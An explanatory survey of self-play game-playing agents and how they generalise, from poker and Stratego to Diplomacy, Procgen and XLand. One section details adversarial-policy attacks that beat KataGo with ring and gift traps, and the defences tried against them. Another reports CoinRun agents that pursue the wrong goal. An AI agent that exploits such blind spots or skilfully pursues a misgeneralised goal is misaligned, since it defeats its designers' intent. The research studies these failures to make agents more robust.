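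OpenAI Five used a simpler remedy for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It trained partly against its current version and partly against a pool of past versions, with no human games, though its designers added rewards for intermediate achievements to the reward for winning. Bakhtin and colleagues count teammates who share all their information as a single player, so the guarantee for two-player games still applies. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a version of the game restricted to 17 heroes. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players still found ways to exploit it.

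### Poker and regret

Hidden information causes a further problem for the AlphaZero approach. In Go, the value of a move depends only on the position and on what the players do next. In poker, the value of a large bet also depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. A bluff works only if the player sometimes bets the same way with a strong hand, so a program cannot evaluate each decision on its own.

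Poker programs solved this with regret minimisation. An action's regret is the total extra reward the player would have earned by always choosing it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version called regret matching, in which a program ignores actions with negative regret and chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its regret.

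Suppose a program plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and the opponent plays scissors. The program's mixture earns 0 on average, while rock would have earned 1 and paper −1. A move's regret is how much more it would have earned than the program's strategy did, so the regrets are 1 for rock, −1 for paper and 0 for scissors. The program plays moves in proportion to their positive total regrets, so it plays rock next. If the opponent then plays paper, the program loses 1. Paper would have done better by 1 and scissors by 2, which brings the totals to 1 for rock, 0 for paper and 2 for scissors. The program next plays rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds. When two such programs play each other in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Halving the remaining exploitability takes at most about four times as many rounds. Poker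 programs track regrets in a similar way for every decision in the game.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, used methods of this kind to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* how it first computed a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game. As each hand progressed, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of it that still fitted the blueprint. Communications of the ACM reported that in January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days and won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) A short match would have proved little because poker involves so much luck, but this result was significant at the 99.98% level. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, had lost a similar contest.

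Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019 and also reached a superhuman level. Regret minimisation isn't generally guaranteed to work with six players, but it seems to work in poker because the players have little reason to cooperate.

### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

The search methods behind the poker programs need more computation as the number of hands or arrangements a player could be hiding grows. A Texas hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

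DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claimed that it had reached human expert level. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, where it ranked third. But most strong players had already left Gravon, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

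Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos that beat the best humans at a tiny fraction of the cost of earlier efforts. In a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the game's most decorated player, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had a fair chance to find weaknesses. He had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

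| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for 7 days, plus 4 for 4 days |
| Cost at 2025 rental prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one developer's memory of how long training took. Both costs cover only a final training run and exclude the researchers' time, but the gap is several hundredfold, so even large errors in either figure would not close it.

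Ataraxos trains against its current self. To avoid cycling, its training penalises the policy for moving away from random play and limits how much each update can change it. In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty pulls the learner towards playing each move a third of the time, so its strategy spirals in towards that mix instead of circling it for ever. Ataraxos starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both together. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, often easy to exploit, and less able to learn.

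Ataraxos also searches during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best. Search added about 120 Elo points. When Sokota and colleagues made the search disregard the original probabilities, the program was about 360 points weaker than with no search, because the search had exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

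The same techniques produced an agent that beat three leading players of Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per side. Sokota and colleagues still needed a fast, accurate simulator for each game, and their Stratego simulator could process millions of moves per second.

### Generals.io and plain self-play

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses the game to test whether a league or a pool of past versions of the agent is necessary. The agent trained only against the current version of itself, without human games. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

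Random players almost never capture a distant base, so training began with the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart. The distance then grew in stages to the 17 or more steps of the real game. For matches, Straka and colleagues also used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Except early in training, this averaged network beat the latest one at every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it retains effective play against opponents that the latest network no longer faces. If so, it resembles fictitious play and requires little extra computation, although averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its policies.

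Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent then played on the public ladder for two months from a laptop, at two moves per second, the same pace as human players. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The ladder has more than 5,000 players, according to Straka and Schmid's ICML 2026 abstract.

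An earlier Generals.io agent by the same two researchers used human replays, extra rewards and a population of opponents, but only reached the top 25. Its successor shows that plain self-play can be enough for strong play in a fairly complex game with hidden information. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, however, so this result does not show that AlphaStar's league was unnecessary.

### Superhuman and exploitable at once

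These match results show how well a program does over a limited number of games against people trying to beat it. They do not measure its exploitability, which can remain high in a superhuman program, as it did in KataGo.

The clearest measurement in this group of games comes from DORA, an agent for the board game Diplomacy that Bakhtin and colleagues trained from scratch in 2021. Diplomacy normally has seven players, but a popular variant has only two, France and Austria. DORA scored 87% in 26 games of this variant against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The humans could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. The researchers also kept DORA fixed and trained a new agent solely to beat it. The new agent won 90.5% of its games, and 85.8% when DORA did extra searching for good moves.

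The minimax guarantee therefore describes ideal self-play, and real programs for large games stop well short of it.

### Where the guarantee ends

No opponent can exploit a minimax policy, so two minimax players who trained separately can still be evenly matched. In a cooperative game, a policy that works with one partner can fail with another. For example, suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and score a point if they pass safely. They can do this equally well by both keeping left or both keeping right. A learner that trains with copies of itself will settle on one convention and score perfectly, but it will crash into a partner who settled on the other. More training does not help, because nothing in the game indicates which convention strangers use.

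Language is an extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that agents that learned without human data to cooperate through free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The problem also arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game without free conversation. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few limited hints. Two copies of an agent might use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card", which would baffle a human partner. Sokota and colleagues' agent averages 24.65 points out of 25 in two-player games with a copy of itself, with a perfect score in 78% of games. These results don't measure how well it would play with a stranger. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in earlier studies, simple self-play agents did poorly in Hanabi with humans or human-like partners.

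Some researchers have tried to solve this problem without human data. One method, tested in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, trains an agent with varied partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of them, so that it cannot rely on one private convention. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that such methods had some success in simplified settings but had not yet proved competitive with humans in large cooperative games.

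### Diplomacy from scratch

Full Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone gives orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies need to anticipate each other's orders. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk to each other.

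Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on this version, again with no human data. To test how well it played with agents it had not trained with, they placed a single agent among six copies of another. If all the agents were equally good, each would score one seventh, or 14.3%. Two of the other agents, DipNet and SearchBot, were based on human play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) had trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, and SearchBot added a one-turn search to a similar network.

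| Single agent | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was skilled enough to do well among the weaker DipNet agents, but it fell below par among SearchBots, and SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. The fourth result is the most telling because those agents used the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. They could not have differed much in skill, yet one copy from one run playing against six from the other scored about half of par, apparently because each run had developed its own conventions.

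The agent that started from human data used a similar learning method but did far better among SearchBots. The starting point therefore determined whose conventions an agent learned, and self-play that began from human conventions could improve on human play.

### Anchoring self-play to human play

A human starting point may not be enough, because self-play can gradually drift away from it. Bakhtin and colleagues' next agent, Diplodocus, had a permanent anchor. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives a probability τ(a) for each action a. During self-play, each player maximises

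average reward − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where the KL divergence measures how far the player's policy π departs from the human one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If Q(a) is the average reward for action a, the best policy under this rule is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and humans choose it 10% of the time, while another is worth 0.4 and humans choose it 90% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses the better action 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering λ therefore shifts play from human-like to mostly reward-seeking.

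Diplodocus combines the two. In training, it models players with a range of λ values, because people vary in how closely they follow common habits. In an actual game, it models the other players in this human-like way but uses a very small λ to choose most of its own moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six humans. The humans knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each:

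| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | learned to beat imitations of humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each also picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

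The scores have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to luck. DORA had beaten top players at the two-player version of the game, but it scored slightly below average when playing with six people.

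## Does a superhuman player stay superhuman against an opponent trying to break it?

A match record measures how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets, which is its average-case skill, while exploitability measures its worst-case skill. The attack on KataGo by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough evidence of how much the two can differ.

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to beat one particular player. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies to beat simulated humanoids at contests such as wrestling and football. The humanoids had learned by self-play but performed below human level, so they may have lost because they were not very good. KataGo was a harder target because it was already superhuman, and self-play should have removed any weakness that was easy to find.

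### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed while their adversary played about a million games. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not look at its weights.

The adversary learned by the AlphaZero method with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search also took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of its own, so it could find moves that would be terrible against a competent human but win against KataGo. To save computation, the search usually assumed that KataGo played without looking ahead, and this approximation was good enough.

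The first successful attack exploited the way games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But training a new adversary against the patched program exposed a different weakness, which the unpatched program shared.

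### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent fills the last empty point bordering a group, the whole group comes off the board.

The adversary starts by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with a closed ring of its own stones, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the outside, trapping the ring between the wall and the stones in the middle. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures the ring, which is big enough to decide the game.

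In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary placed the bait around move 20 and began its encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

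Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on an online server for a month, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games. So novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else. The spinning-top picture suggests that a player as strong as KataGo should rarely be part of such a cycle.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and each side plays both colours equally often, KataGo averaged about −0.95, whereas perfect play would guarantee an average of at least 0. Its exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, almost as high as that of a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. The ring was much harder to find than the reply to rock, though, and took a great deal of computation.

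### Other programs, and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the attack more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on its server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. The attack is therefore a general strategy that people can understand and adapt, rather than a fixed sequence of moves that works against only one network.

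Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent to beat a private re-creation of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent won 65% of games when the re-creation used 800 visits per move. They estimate that the re-creation's strength at that setting was between that of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

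After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, though it was 65% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but the shape inside the ring was slightly different.

They also found a new weakness, the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, Wu suggested that this happens because the same shape is common in normal games, where it is harmless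 and the rule against repetition almost never matters. The network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force, which suggests that it has learned to ignore the rule.

Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took an older adversary and trained it further against the May version. It learned to build a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This extra training took less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo.

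Their second defence was an arms race. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until it stopped improving. A new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo, and this cycle ran for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then tested it against a new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions. This adversary also found a ring attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's training computation. A person who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

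The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training, an adversary still beat it in 78% of games at that setting.

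The transformer's mistakes depend specifically on the ring. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, Black is winning, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 80% at 512 visits. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly dropped to 2%.

### Is self-play the cause?

Since the attack works on both architectures, Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause. Playing against a copy with the same blind spot does not push KataGo to explore these shapes. Wu's explanation is similar. Normal games contain enough fights between large groups for a network to learn them reasonably well, but rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other groups does not carry over to them. There are also many kinds of ring fight, which differ for example in the size of the ring and whether the stones inside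 it can survive, and an adversary only has to find one that the network misjudges.

The transformer's training history fits this account. Its vulnerability to the original adversary appeared early and grew as the program became stronger, so more self-play did not correct the mistake. All the programs known to share the weakness also seem to use AlphaZero-style training, though this is partly a guess because two are closed-source.

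But this is an argument by elimination, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could instead be deep learning in general. The failed defences give some support to this. Adding many examples of rings should have largely solved the problem if their rarity in self-play were the only cause, yet the network learned the examples and failed on close variations. Architecture may also matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the ring attack's average success rate dropped significantly from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

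Self-play seems to have failed to find the weakness, but it is much less clear whether self-play is also why the weakness is so hard to remove. A better test would be to attack an equally strong Go program trained another way, such as in a league like AlphaStar's or with DeepNash's penalties against cycling. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods but did not try them.

### How much do search and the defences help?

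More search makes KataGo harder to beat, and the defences helped too:

| Defender | Attacker's total training, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
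| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against a ninth-round attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against the fresh attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

(The 10% in the top row is lower than Wang and colleagues' own figure of 14% because Tseng and colleagues revised the estimate of KataGo's training computation upwards.)

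The last row is the best result for the defence. An attack that succeeded at 512 visits, well above the superhuman level, rarely worked at 4,096. Further training did not help that adversary, and a second, fresh one had the same limit. But the same defender, even with much more search, was still vulnerable to the ninth-round attacker in the row above.

To see why search helps only up to a point, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But adversaries that train against more search learn to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games KataGo had played with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

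The defences also increased the computation needed for an attack. The original adversary could win 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Nearly as much further training against the May 2023 version brought the finished adversary's win rate to only 47%. Defending against a known attack takes much less computation. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries needed 18 times as much as the defender. This is the main reason for optimism, because a defender that could generate enough varied attacks might eventually run out of weaknesses. But it would have to cover every variation, since an attacker needs only one that works.

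One could also object that the test is unfair, because no human professional has to face an opponent that has practised a million times against a frozen copy of them. Tseng and colleagues answer this with a standard they call human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment without knowing what comes next, would reliably do much better. KataGo fails even the weakest version, because an amateur can defend against these attacks practically every time.

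The attacks do not change how well KataGo plays against ordinary opponents. People had trained with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Researchers still rely on its evaluations of normal positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo's predictions of who will control each part of the board to measure how tense a position is.

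This reassurance only covers opponents who do not know about the weakness. Once an attack is public, people can copy it, though some versions are harder than others. Pelrine beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt by imitating the large-ring adversary. Another ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search. KataGo is therefore superhuman as long as its opponents are not deliberately exploiting it. That condition hardly matters for teaching Go, but it would matter a great deal for a system that people had strong reasons, such as money, to defeat.

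### Where things stand in 2026

DORA's losses in two-player Diplomacy showed that strong programs can have this problem in games other than Go. Researchers are developing ways to look for such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a wide variety of situations where a policy fails, without training an adversary. It also works on any type of agent, whereas Wang and colleagues built their attack around KataGo's search and network.

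*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies adversarial play to networks that generate game moves one after another, as a language model generates words. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes an illegal reply most likely. This tests whether the network has learned the rules, a more basic question than how well it plays.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The project began releasing larger networks that same month and was still updating the program in August 2026, so the published attacks do not show whether today's KataGo is still vulnerable. A good record against the old adversaries would not settle the question either, because earlier versions also learned to beat those adversaries and then lost to new ones. A more informative test would be to train a new adversary against the current network, using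 at least as much compute as the earlier successful attacks.

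## Can an agent trained in some simulated worlds cope with new ones?

KataGo loses to ring attacks in a game whose board and rules never change. In many other tasks the environment itself changes. A video game has new levels, and a cleaning robot has to work in rooms it has never seen. To measure how well an agent copes, researchers take a family of similar environments, train the agent on some of them and test it on the others. The generalisation gap is the difference between its average scores:

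gap = average score in training environments − average score in held-out environments.

A small gap is good only if both scores are high, because an agent that fails everywhere has no gap either.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing, so they could not show whether agents performed worse in new ones. MuZero's Atari record, from the following year, has this limitation because MuZero was scored on the same games it trained on.

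### How many levels does it take?

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a simple platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching obstacles, some of which move. The coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels. The researchers trained separate agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels with no further learning.

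| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent that had mastered 100 levels of a platform game still failed a third of new levels from the same generator. A person who has finished that many levels can usually play the next. The agents had to train on thousands of levels before they did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. These figures are for the better of two network designs. Agents with an older, smaller design solved only 88% of new levels even after training on 16,000.

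The number of training worlds an agent needs also depends on the game. In one game, the agent must get through randomly generated mazes, seeing only the cells around it and remembering where it has been. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues found that several standard remedies for overfitting helped, including penalising large weights and covering random patches of the picture during training. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Combining the standard remedies brought little further gain, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

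The next year, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set grew past a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers attribute the rise to the many easy levels in a large set, where an agent can learn skills that it then uses on the hard ones.

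Another of their experiments shows how misleading a training score can be. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as agents train on Atari games, so that an agent reached the next level only by completing the current one. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

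The exact thresholds are now out of date. They apply to small networks that learned each game from scratch, and in both studies larger networks did better with the same number of levels. The method of measurement has held up better, as has the finding that an agent needs variety in training to handle variety later.

### The skill transfers, the aim does not

Even an agent that performs as well on new levels as on its training levels can fail if the new levels later differ in a way that training never covered. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

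Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps the abilities it learned but applies them to the wrong goal. A "goal" here means only the reward that an agent's behaviour appears to maximise, and they give a formal test for it. Let τ be a record of everything an agent does in the new environment. The test compares two explanations of τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R,

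p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) · η(d), summed over possible policies d that do not pursue any reward.

The weights η represent how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand. When the agent earns little of the intended reward, it is competently pursuing something else if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, and has stopped functioning well if p_dev is larger. The researchers calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world, so for games like CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

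The agents did not ignore the coin completely. Many agents pick it up by accident because it lies in their path, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin slightly more often. *CoinRun* (2023) later found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin.

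That agent had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than it takes to close the ordinary generalisation gap in CoinRun. Having so many levels did not help because in every one, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. An agent needs training levels in which the two earn different rewards, though it may not need many. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

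Agents coped less well in other games. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

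It is not always clear that the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. To settle this, the designers would have had to include yellow objects of other shapes and lines of other colours in the training.

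Testing on ordinary held-out levels cannot detect this problem, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal gets a full score there too. Langosco and colleagues also argue that the problem may be more dangerous than incompetence. An agent that no longer functions can cause accidents, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes.

### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

To give an agent more varied training, designers can vary the whole game as well as the layout of its levels. DeepMind tried this with XLand, a simulated 3D world introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a landscape, a goal and sometimes other players. The training program chose new tasks to suit the agents' current ability, and each new generation of agents began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely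 on only a small percentage of the tasks held out of training, and those tasks were impossible for humans too.

The follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added hidden rules that an agent has to discover by experiment. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, both might vanish and be replaced by a purple cube and a black cube. With these rules, XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks. Even a well-trained agent cannot know at the start which objects combine, so it has to learn during the test.

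DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. In training it got up to six trials per task, or at most four minutes of experience. The world resets after each trial, but the agent's memory does not. If a wrong combination destroys an object the agent needs, it loses that trial but can try something else on the next. Because training rewarded the agent over many such series of trials, it learned to explore early, remember what happened and use the result. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so whatever the agent learns about a task then is held in its memory.

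AdA adapted to new tasks that people had designed by hand about as fast as trained human players did. It could also improve by watching a demonstration from a first-person view. According to its developers, three things made this possible:

- Training covered a huge range of tasks.
- The memory was a transformer, which can look back at specific earlier moments. A standard recurrent network, an older type of memory that compresses the past into a running summary, could not adapt in these tasks.
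- The training program selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. It filtered out unsuitable tasks, partly by comparing the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing, and kept an archive of those on which the agent seemed to have the most left to gain.

The 10^40 tasks are less varied than they sound, because they are combinations of the same parts. They all use the same physics, kinds of object and formal language for stating goals, so an agent that adapts to new XLand tasks may fail in another game. AdA also loses its memory when it moves to a new task, so it cannot use what it discovered in the previous one.

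Google DeepMind's more recent SIMA 2 is designed to work in many virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent could hold a conversation, reason about its instructions and complete complex tasks in games it had not trained on. It could also act in photorealistic worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments. It improved with practice in these new worlds, using only experience it had generated itself. However, its memory of recent events is fairly short because it has to respond quickly.

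SIMA 2 therefore copes with a much wider range of worlds than AdA, which was trained and tested only in XLand. But SIMA 2 is built on a foundation model, a large network that first learned from broad data outside the games, so its success does not show how well it would have done with practice in simulated worlds alone.

### A learning method can transfer when a policy does not

The agents above enter a new world with a policy that is either fixed or adapts through memory. A designer can instead reuse only the learning method and train a new policy, as DeepMind did when it trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game.

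People designed AlphaZero's learning method. In *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), a computer discovered one instead. An ordinary learning rule, like TD-Gammon's, is an equation. *DiscoRL* replaces the equation with a second network, the meta-network, which receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and determines what the agent should learn from them.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless at first. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and calculate how to change the meta-network so that agents that learn from it will do better. After many rounds, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

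Researchers used 57 Atari games to produce a learning rule called Disco57, which they tested on Procgen and on a set of 3D tasks called DMLab-30. They then added Procgen and DMLab-30 to the training environments to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games not used to train either version. The rules performed well in games with very different observations and actions, and they improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) notes that an earlier rule of this type, Learned Policy Gradient, had already carried over from simple grid worlds to Atari.

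Variety therefore seems to help a learning rule as well as an ordinary agent. A rule that transfers can save researchers from designing an algorithm for each new problem. But a new agent trained with Disco103 still starts out knowing nothing about its game, so it needs a simulator, a reward and a great deal of experience.

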